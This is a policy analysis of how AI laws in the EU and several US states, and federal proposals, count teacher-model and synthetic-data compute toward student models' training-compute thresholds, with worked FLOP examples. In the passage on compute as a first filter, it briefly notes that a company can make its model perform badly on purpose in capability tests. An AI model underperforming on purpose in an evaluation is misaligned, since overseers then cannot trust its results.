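# Attributing teacher and data-generation compute to student models: the proposed rules

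## How one model trains another, and where the compute is spent

Several laws use a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took to train, to decide which AI models to regulate. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Counting was fairly simple when developers trained each model from scratch on text that people had written. Many developers now train a new model, the student, partly on the outputs of an older and usually larger one, the teacher. Training the teacher also took compute, so anyone checking whether the student exceeds a legal threshold has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to include in the student's count.

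The question is recent. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Whether other compute was counted therefore made little difference to the total.

### Why laws count operations

A model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. A training run of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips a week at full speed.

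The case for regulating by training compute starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it, and it rises with spending, so small developers mostly stay out of scope. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

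They argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who cuts training compute will generally end up with a weaker model. A good teacher model weakens this link between compute and capability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

Three compute thresholds come up repeatedly. The lowest, 10^23 FLOP, is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will normally treat a model trained with more compute than this as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text. The model's provider then takes on duties to document it and adopt a copyright policy. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train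 a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

The AI Act itself presumes that a model carries systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider may argue that a model above this threshold lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

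The American state laws set a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. California's governor signed the first of them in September 2025, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

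### Six operations to train, two to generate

Two rules of thumb do nearly all the arithmetic in this subject, and both come from looking at what one parameter does.

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Most of the work on a token is matrix multiplication, in which the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. This gives an estimate of two operations per parameter for each token in a forward pass, which is one trip through the model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave this estimate, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives it the same way.

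Generating text needs nothing more than forward passes, one for each new token:

generation compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

In training, a backward pass follows the forward one. The computer works out how the error would change if each parameter changed. It also works out how the error would change with each of a layer's inputs, because it needs that to carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each of these two jobs costs about as much as the forward pass, which is why *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) puts the backward pass at double. Two operations forward and four backward make six:

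training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also arrives at six operations per parameter per token for training, by tripling the two used in the forward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still counts six operations for training and a single forward pass for text that a model generates.

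The word "active" is there because many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through a few of many parallel blocks, and the other blocks perform no operations on it. The Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, is for dense models, in which every parameter is active. One of its worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under the lowest EU threshold.

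Both formulas omit the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. Under the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the ratio of this omitted compute to the compute already counted is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside it). With a width of 16,384, a context of 8,192 tokens adds about 4%. A context of 200,000 tokens would double the total, so the short formula can understate the compute a teacher uses to write very long answers.

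To save memory, developers often repeat the forward pass during training, which raises the actual count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets providers leave out the repetition and accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. Errors of that size matter little compared with the choice of whether to include the teacher's compute, which can change the total more than tenfold.

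### What the student receives

Developers have three main ways of training a student on a teacher. They differ in what passes from one model to the other.

Distillation from logits requires access to the teacher's logits, the internal scores that a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. In ordinary training on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the target after "is" assigns 100% probability to "Canberra" and zero to everything else. The loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to "Canberra".

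In distillation the developer runs the same sentence through the teacher and uses the teacher's whole distribution as the target. That might be 90% Canberra, 7% Sydney and 2% Melbourne, with the last 1% spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. The loss becomes

loss = − Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a)

with the sum running over every token a in the vocabulary, and training pulls the student's distribution towards the teacher's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, mention one popular explanation of why this helps, which is that the relative probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. (Sydney is a more sensible mistake than Toronto.) They also report that researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

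In this process, the teacher makes one forward pass over each token of the distillation data and generates no text. The developer can store the logits and reuse them to train another student.

Training on generated text does not require the teacher's logits. The developer collects prompts, and the teacher answers them one token at a time, drawing each token from its distribution. The developer then filters out answers that are wrong or badly written and trains the student on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. At each position, the student receives only the token the teacher drew, not the probabilities it was drawn from.

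Training on a teacher's text gives the student much less information per token than training on its logits, but the text can be of a kind that is scarce on the internet, such as worked solutions to hard problems. The method requires only the teacher's text, so it is open to paying customers of another company's model and to anyone who downloads a dataset. Generating the text can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, whose training text came in large part from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Epoch AI estimates the compute for generation at about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for training on logits and calls training on generated text "synthetic data generation", while many developers and lawyers call both "distillation".

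Pruning followed by distillation begins with a copy of the teacher. The developer estimates how much each layer or unit contributes to the output and deletes those that contribute least. The resulting smaller model performs badly, so the developer distils the intact original into it, and a fairly short training run recovers much of the lost performance. Nvidia built its Minitron models this way. The student starts with many of the teacher's parameters, which already hold the results of the teacher's training run, and then trains on its logits, whereas a student that starts from random parameters learns from the teacher only through its outputs.

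Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a large set of controlled experiments on logit distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and the experiments used up to 512 billion tokens of data. The teacher's size and training length affected the student only through the teacher's prediction error. Two teachers that predict text equally well should therefore produce equally good students, even if one took far more compute to train. Past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student, apparently because the student could no longer imitate it.

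So the benefit to the student of each FLOP spent on the teacher varies. The experiments used modestly sized models and English web text, and measured prediction error, so they are weaker evidence about a large student that learns reasoning from generated solutions.

### Three quantities

Disputes about attribution are over which of three amounts of compute to count: the compute used to train the student, to generate the teacher's outputs, and to train the teacher. Epoch AI lists the same three for distillation and notes that policies typically count only the student's training.

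Busbridge and colleagues write them as one equation. With the two rules of thumb put in, it reads

total ≈ 6 N_S D_S + g × 2 N_T D_S + t × 6 N_T D_T

where N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T the teacher's. (With generated text, the number of tokens that the teacher writes takes the place of D_S in the middle term.) The factors g and t are dials that run from 0 to 1. Setting g to 1 counts the teacher's outputs, and setting t to 1 counts its training.

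The equation was meant for developers planning a budget, who have good reasons to set t and g differently. If the teacher already exists, the compute used to train it has already been spent, so t is 0. If the developer has also stored the logits from an earlier project, g is 0 as well.

When the researchers counted all of the teacher's training compute toward a single student, distillation never beat ordinary training with the same total compute. Distillation does better only if the teacher already exists or has some other use, and only up to a certain amount of student compute, after which ordinary training catches up. A developer who is watching costs will therefore rarely train a teacher for one student. This bears directly on the legal question, because the teacher will usually be a product in its own right or serve a family of students, and its training compute will be shared across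 those uses.

### One student, several totals

Suppose a teacher has 400 billion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. It then generates 2 trillion tokens of text. The student has 30 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the 2 trillion from the teacher. The other 8 trillion come from ordinary sources.

| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
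| Generation | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Teacher's training | 6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 |

The teacher's text makes up only a fifth of the student's training data, but generating it takes nearly as much compute as the student's entire training. Generation takes only two operations per active parameter for each token, but the teacher has more than thirteen times as many active parameters as the student, so generating a token takes over four times as much compute as training the student on one. Training the teacher takes about 27 times as much compute as training the student.

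The student's own training compute is 18% of the 10^25 threshold. Adding the compute used to generate its training data brings the total to 3.4 × 10^24, or 34%. Adding the teacher's training compute as well brings it to 5.14 × 10^25, about five times the threshold. Whether the student exceeds 10^25 therefore depends on what is counted. The choice makes no difference at the other two thresholds, 10^23 and 10^26, because all three totals fall between them.

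The amount of compute also depends on the distillation technique. If the developer had instead distilled from logits on all 10 trillion tokens, the teacher's forward passes would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the student's training would bring the total to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold.

The candidate rules give this student the following answers:

- The own-run rule counts only the operations of the student's own training, which leaves the student well below 10^25.
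- The generation rule adds the compute that the teacher spent producing the student's data, and the student is still below.
- Full inheritance adds all of the teacher's training compute too, which puts the student far above.
- Status inheritance involves no addition at all: the teacher is above 10^25, so regulators treat the student as they treat the teacher.
- A proportional share charges the student a fraction of the teacher's training compute, fixed by an allocation key such as the number of students, and with generation counted in full this student crosses the line once the fraction exceeds 13.75%.
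- Capability-equivalent compute replaces the sum with an estimate of what ordinary training without a teacher would have needed to match the student's measured performance, so nobody can give the answer until someone has tested the student.

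## What an attribution rule has to decide, and what the count is for

How good an attribution rule is depends on what the regulator wants to use the training compute figure for. The figure can be a proxy for what a model can do and the harm it might cause, a proxy for how well funded the developer is, or a record of the computing that took place. One figure serves all three purposes tolerably well when one company trains one model from scratch on human text, but not when a teacher model is involved.

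### Three uses for one number

The AI Act uses compute as a sign of capability. Under Recital 111, the count covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. For the student in the running example, the own-run figure of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP is probably too low as a sign of capability, because the teacher's text should have made the student better than the same run on ordinary text would have. The full-inheritance figure of 5.14 × 10^25 FLOP is too high. It exceeds the teacher's own 4.8 × 10^25, so a ranking by compute would put the student above the much larger model it learned from.

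If the count is meant to measure the developer's resources, the right figure depends on who paid. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024, for computing alone. At that rate, the student's own training cost about $1.3 million, and the whole chain, including the teacher, cost about $36 million. The larger figure is fair for a company that did everything itself, but the smaller one is fair for a university group that downloaded the teacher's text for free and trained a student on it, even though the two students could be identical.

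A record of physical resources has to count every operation once. Suppose the teacher has ten students like this one, each with its own freshly generated text. The eleven models together took 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under full inheritance, their totals add up to 5.6 × 10^26, nearly seven times the actual amount. The own-run rule leaves out the compute used to generate the text, while the generation rule gives the right sum in this case. Life-cycle assessment, the standard method of environmental accounting, has its own ways of dividing such shared resource use. The AI Act also requires this kind of record, since providers must document a model's compute and energy consumption. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and energy reporting among the matters it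 put off.

So the generation rule exactly records the compute physically used, but it is a weak indicator of capability, and it reflects the developer's wealth only if the developer paid for the generation. Most of the dispute over teacher compute concerns capability, because the thresholds exist to find models that might be dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. It loosely predicts a model's error, which loosely predicts the model's abilities, which loosely predict its risk. Heim and Koessler still argue for using compute because it avoids the practical problems of the alternatives. Tests of a model's capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can run them before the model exists, they take a lot of work, and a company can make its model do badly on purpose. Direct estimates of risk are even harder,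 and the number of users is unknown before release.

They then argue that a crude metric should trigger light, reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model, and that the evaluation results should decide which burdensome safeguards the developer must keep. Other laws work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, although user numbers are a poor measure of how harmful a platform is. The argument still has supporters. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen, but notes that they do not govern what happens after training.

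An attribution rule can therefore be somewhat inaccurate and still be useful, as long as few models pass the filter. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, four outside experts suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*). They think the present threshold catches too many and recommend raising it to 10^26, where the choice of rule would no longer matter for the student in the example. Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Full inheritance would further increase the number of models to examine, since a teacher above the threshold with ten students would count as eleven models.

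Heim and Koessler would also keep the count simple by including only pre-training compute. They reason that the scaling laws describe pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to it (14% is the highest figure they knew of for a language model), and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so regulators would have to keep re-measuring. The second reason has weakened, since Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, estimate that post-training made up about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. They include post-training in their count. Leaving it out also misses gains in capability. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

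### What every rule has to settle

Any attribution rule, however simple, gives an answer to six questions, sometimes by leaving them out.

- Which stages count? Besides the student's training there is the generation of its data, the filtering of that data, the teacher's pre-training and fine-tuning, and the experiments that failed.
- Whose compute counts? The teacher may belong to the student's developer, to a supplier who charges by the token, or to a stranger who published a dataset.
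- How many generations back does the count go? The teacher may have learned from an older model, which had a teacher of its own.
- What share of the teacher does the student carry? The teacher wrote a fifth of the example student's data. A rule could charge the student for the whole teacher, for a fifth of it, or for one part in however many students there are.
- When is the figure final? It could be fixed before training or at release, or it could change each time the teacher gets another student.
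- What evidence will do? A regulator might accept hardware logs, invoices, a supplier's statement, an estimate from published parameter counts, or the student's test scores.

### Tests for a good rule

The compute count should rise and fall with capability. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme case where it does not. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, while a model with 235 billion parameters scored 85.7% and reportedly needed nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. The larger model has only about 30 times as many parameters, so for the compute ratio to hold, the smaller one would have to have trained on about 1/2,000 as much text. The ratio almost certainly leaves out both the teacher and the pre-training of the small model's base, and counts little more than the final distillation.

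Counting the whole teacher does not fix this. Busbridge and colleagues found that only the teacher's prediction error affects the student, so a developer who spends twice the compute to train a teacher of the same quality gets the same student with nearly twice the count. Past a certain point, using more compute to improve the teacher makes the student worse, even though it raises the count.

A developer also needs to know the figure before training ends. The AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed the threshold, and Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider normally knows this shortly before pre-training starts, when it commits its chips. The developer has the own-run figure by then, but may not have a share that depends on the number of students. If the example student's count includes an equal share of its teacher's training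 compute plus all the compute used to generate its own data, it is above 10^25 FLOP while the teacher has seven students. An eighth student, perhaps a year after the first one's release, brings all of them below the threshold.

Someone also has to be able to check the figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK all rely on numbers that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. A cloud company can help check the student's training compute, since *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that the total compute a customer used is an upper limit on the compute of any single job it ran. But if the developer bought the 2 trillion tokens from another company, the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP of generation happened on that company's machines, where neither the developer nor its cloud provider can see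 it. Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declare. A well-taught student would prompt an investigation even if its developer had reported everything correctly.

Double counting can occur within a single model's total, as well as across a family of students. Suppose a third model learns from both the teacher and the student of the running example, and its training run is the same size as the student's. If its developer adds the full totals of the two models it learned from, the teacher's training is counted twice, and the sum is 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold in California and New York. With the teacher counted once, the sum is about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

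An attribution rule should give the same result when the same work is rearranged. If a rule counts only the compute used by the student's developer and its subsidiaries, the developer could move the teacher into an independent company and receive the text as a free public dataset. The count would then fall by 4.96 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the same chips would do the same work.

Last, the rule should not penalize developers for safety work. If a developer has the teacher read all 10 trillion training tokens once to remove dangerous material, that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this to the compute for generation and the student's training raises the total from 3.4 × 10^24 to 1.14 × 10^25, over the EU threshold, even though the student is no more capable and probably safer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would exempt work done only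 to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques used in training, because these are hard to tell apart from techniques that add capability and often do both. Their concern is reasonable for fine-tuning, where teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both better behaved and more useful, but screening data for dangerous material is much easier to identify as safety work.

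### The Joint Research Centre framework

Erben and colleagues propose one of the more detailed answers to these questions, though it does not bind the Commission. They expect training methods to change too quickly for any list of countable techniques to last, so they count compute by default. A developer may exclude an operation only by showing that it does not contribute directly to the parameter updates of the final deployed model. In doubtful cases, a computation counts if it itself updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state.

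The second criterion is based on whether the material can be reused. Making material that other developers could also train on resembles compiling an ordinary dataset, which nobody counts toward a particular model's compute, whereas making material that is useful only to the model in training is part of that training.

The rules also require developers to estimate their compute both from hardware use and from parameters and tokens, then average the results, because the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 models. The main text calls for a geometric mean and the annex for a harmonic one. With estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it. Developers need not track in detail operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks.

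The first case study is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Choosing each move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on the move took about 10^11. Counting only the training would leave out more than 99% of this compute. The framework counts the self-play on the grounds that the games reflected the program's skill at the time and would be much less useful to another model. This difference in usefulness is a matter of degree, since earlier Go programs had learned from the games of human experts. Still, the case makes it hard to defend a blanket rule that generating data never counts as training.

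The second case is the stage in which Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned which answers people prefer. Several outside models and Tülu itself answered a set of prompts, GPT-4o or a similar model graded the answers, and the developers paired good answers with bad ones. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated the probability of each answer, and training adjusted the model relative to those probabilities. The framework excludes the compute used to produce the prompts, answers, grades and pairs because they are reusable. It counts the compute for the training itself and for the frozen copy's probabilities, which are of no use to any other model.

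This stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in total, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training, which puts it far below the 20% mark. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues concede that steps that use so little compute can matter for risk, which is why the regulator may ask for them anyway.

They also consider whether to count the compute used to train the models that helped Tülu as part of Tülu's own total, and find two obstacles that would remain even if every developer disclosed its compute. Nobody can say how much of a helper model's training compute contributed to the quality of the data it generated. And even if someone measured the resulting improvement in the final model, there would be no accepted way to convert it back into FLOP. This is a serious problem for any rule meant to assign a student its true share of the teacher's compute, but it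 matters less for a rule that applies a fixed convention.

#### Distillation and synthetic data

When a student trains on text written by a teacher, Erben and colleagues recommend counting neither the teacher's training compute nor the compute used to generate the text, partly for practical reasons. A developer may generate ten or a hundred answers for each one it keeps, and it is unclear whether the discarded answers should count. If the 2 trillion tokens in the running example were the best tenth of what the teacher wrote, generating all of it took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold before the student's training begins. Records are also often missing. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. An auditor will also struggle to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, and even more to identify the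 model.

By contrast, the framework counts distillation from a teacher's probabilities. Of the teacher's compute, it includes only the forward passes, because the teacher is frozen. A helper model's training counts only if the two models train each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one model makes fake images and the other learns to spot them.

For the running example, the framework gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the student learns from the teacher's text, and 9.8 × 10^24 if it learns from logits on all 10 trillion tokens. A developer close to the threshold could get under it by switching from logits to text.

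The framework's own criteria do not really support treating stored logits differently from synthetic text. When a frozen teacher reads a fixed set of documents, its logits do not depend on the student, so under the reuse test they belong in the same category as synthetic text. Logits are specific to one student only if the teacher is scoring text that this student has just written. The framework's annex does list the attribution of distillation as an open problem.

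For a model that starts from existing parameters, Erben and colleagues suggest counting the compute of the most expensive model that went into it, instead of the sum. They do not discuss pruning, but on a literal reading, a student pruned from the example teacher would start with a count of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas a student that started from random parameters and learned from the same teacher's text would be assigned none of the teacher's compute.

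Excluding synthetic text is also hard to reconcile with the law, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, because Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The exclusion is also hard to measure with the hardware-based estimates they prefer for regulation, since hardware logs cannot separate generation from training when both run on the same chips. They themselves advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques.

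The framework lets a developer work out nearly all of the figure in advance from its own records, without asking another company how it trained its model. However, the figure can make a student with a very strong teacher look like a modest model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat at least some distilled models differently. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the total for a smaller variant distilled from a larger model also includes the original model's compute.

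## Counting only the student's own training run

The own-run rule counts the compute used to train the student and none of the teacher's compute. In the running example, the student's count is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3.5% of the full-inheritance figure. This includes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP for training on the 2 trillion tokens that the teacher generated, the same amount as if people had written them.

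Reinforcement learning needs a convention for which compute to count, because the student generates answers, receives scores for them and then trains on them. If this student generated 1 trillion tokens, generating them would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP and training on them 1.8 × 10^23. It makes sense to count both, because the student generates the tokens itself as part of the procedure, even though only the training changes its parameters. The new total would be 2.04 × 10^24 FLOP.

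Pruning is a harder case. Suppose the developer instead cuts the teacher down to 30 billion active parameters and retrains the result on 1 trillion tokens. The retraining takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so counting it alone would leave out the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher, which is nearly all the compute that went into the model. Most of the American texts deal with this by adding the earlier model's training compute when a developer modifies that model. They therefore count the compute used to train the parameters a model inherits but, on the most natural reading, not the compute used to produce its training data.

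### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. That total "shall include" computing for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material" modifications the developer later makes to "a preceding foundation model".

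The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the state's RAISE Act to use the same wording for counting compute. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The law firm thinks the federal government may challenge both states' laws, because a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

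On a narrow reading, distilling a teacher into new weights does not modify a preceding foundation model. The teacher is such a model, but distillation leaves its parameters unchanged. "The original training run" is then the student's, and the teacher's compute is not counted. New York's drafting history supports this reading. The March amendment deleted a separate clause on models distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the legislature would hardly have needed that clause if the compute count already included the teacher's.

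A broader reading relies on the word "include", which courts ordinarily take to introduce examples, not a complete list. That leaves the main test, which is how much computing power the developer used to train the model. A student distilled from logits cannot take a training step until the teacher has scored the text, so the teacher's forward passes are arguably part of the computing used in training. They total 8 × 10^24 FLOP if the teacher scores all 10 trillion tokens. Counting the teacher's own training would be much harder to justify, because it happened earlier and usually for other purposes.

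For generated text, the answer depends on whether "computing for the original training run" means only the computing that carries out the run or any computing done for the sake of the run. The wider meaning would include generating text solely for one student. But the work that both legislatures listed (training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning) all changes a model's parameters, and neither legislature mentioned preparing data, although the EU had already named synthetic data generation in its AI Act. A developer could also fairly argue that generating text is no more a part of training than paying people to write it. The narrow reading is therefore stronger for generated text too, but by a smaller margin.

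At a threshold of 10^26, the difference seldom matters yet. The example teacher would have to generate about 123 trillion tokens, six times as many as it trained on, to put the student over the threshold. But if a teacher has 2 trillion active parameters and its developer keeps one answer in ten, about 25 trillion generated tokens are enough, and the student trains on only 2.5 trillion of them.

#### Whose computing

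Both laws also define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If a company downloads an open model that someone else trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24, the result is a frontier model with a count of 1.51 × 10^26. But the company used less than 1% of those operations, so it is probably not a frontier developer.

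The same condition limits the broad reading. A university group that downloads a free dataset has not used the computing power that generated it. The case of a company that buys a teacher's text by the token is less clear. Buying generated text lies somewhere between renting chips from a cloud company, which surely counts as using computing power, and buying a book, which surely does not. Davis Wright Tremaine consider that companies that only use other developers' models, including through an API (an interface through which programs send requests to a model), are not frontier developers. That answers the question for a company that builds an application, but not for one that trains a student on the text it buys.

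New York can easily answer these questions by regulation. The new office that will run its law, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, may adopt any rules needed to implement the law. California's law gives no agency such a general rulemaking power.

### Illinois and the federal bills

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and DLA Piper note that its best-known feature, a yearly outside audit of large developers, starts a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the engrossed text, which predates the signed act and uses California's wording for counting compute. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the signed act as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws.

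The engrossed text defines a frontier developer differently, as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Because this definition omits the words "the person has used", a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has a weaker argument that the law doesn't apply to it.

Representative Jay Obernolte has put forward two versions of a federal law, which count compute differently. The earlier one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft of 2 June, written with Representative Lori Trahan. It counts the original training run "of such model" and the later changes that the model's developer applies "to such model". The clause mentions no preceding model, so this is the clearest example in the group of a rule that counts only a model's own training.

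The draft also defines an AI model as a particular set of parameter values. A student that starts from random parameters is plainly a different set from its teacher, so the teacher's compute is not counted. A pruned student is also a different set, so on a literal reading the count starts at the retraining. The pruned student in the example then has 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 4.8 × 10^25 in California. On the same reading, even a fine-tuned copy would be a new model, but the clause treats fine-tuning as something a developer does to the same model, so the drafters cannot have meant the definition quite that strictly. Someone would therefore have to decide how much pruning makes a new model.

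The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, returns to the states' wording, including "a preceding foundation model", and changes only the catch-all, which is now "other substantial modification". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing weights takes no training compute, so the definition makes little sense in a clause about counting operations. It also weakens any argument that distillation is a modification, because training a separate student does not change how the teacher is deployed. Retraining a pruned model still counts if it is a kind of fine-tuning, which it seems to be.

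The bill would require the Commerce Department to set criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment. Those criteria could clear up the oddity, but they would have to stay within a definition that is about deployment.

### The abandoned federal rules

Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, used the 10^26 threshold before SB 53 did (DLA Piper, 2025). It is no longer in force. Epoch AI interprets the order as counting the combined compute of pre-training and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow), but not synthetic data generation.

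The Commerce Department gave more detail in a January 2025 export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled chips and the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to National Law Review, "operations" covered pre-training and subsequent training. Faegre Drinker (2025) adds that the definition excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data".

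This is the only one of the American texts that expressly addresses data preparation. Having a teacher read 10 trillion tokens to screen out dangerous material is curation, so those 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have counted. Downloading or buying a teacher's text is collection. Generating new text is not obviously curation or collection, and a regulator who wanted to count it could have pointed to that gap. But generation is not pre-training or subsequent training either, so the better reading excludes it.

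The rule did not control open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Perkins Coie explains that a closed model derived from an open one was controlled only if its additional training passed either an absolute limit of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a relative limit of 25%. The open model's own training did not count towards that limit. Even if distillation made a student "derived from" an open teacher, its added training would be 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the absolute limit.

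AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) includes a similar 25% limit in the conditions for approved foreign data centres. These centres could fine-tune a controlled model if that took no more than a quarter of its original training operations. The conditions did not prohibit them from offering models over an API. A customer who could not obtain a model's parameters might therefore still have bought text generated by the model and trained a student on it.

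Officials never enforced any of this. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with a compliance date of 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to Pillsbury. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the responsible under secretary told enforcement staff not to apply it. The department has been slower to repeal the rule formally. In February 2026 it sent a final rule to the White House for review, apparently to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

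On the narrow reading, the texts give these counts for a new student trained on the teacher's text and for the pruned one:

| Text | Status | New student (FLOP) | Pruned student (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | 1.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | Effective 1 January 2027 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Effective 1 January 2027 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
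| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
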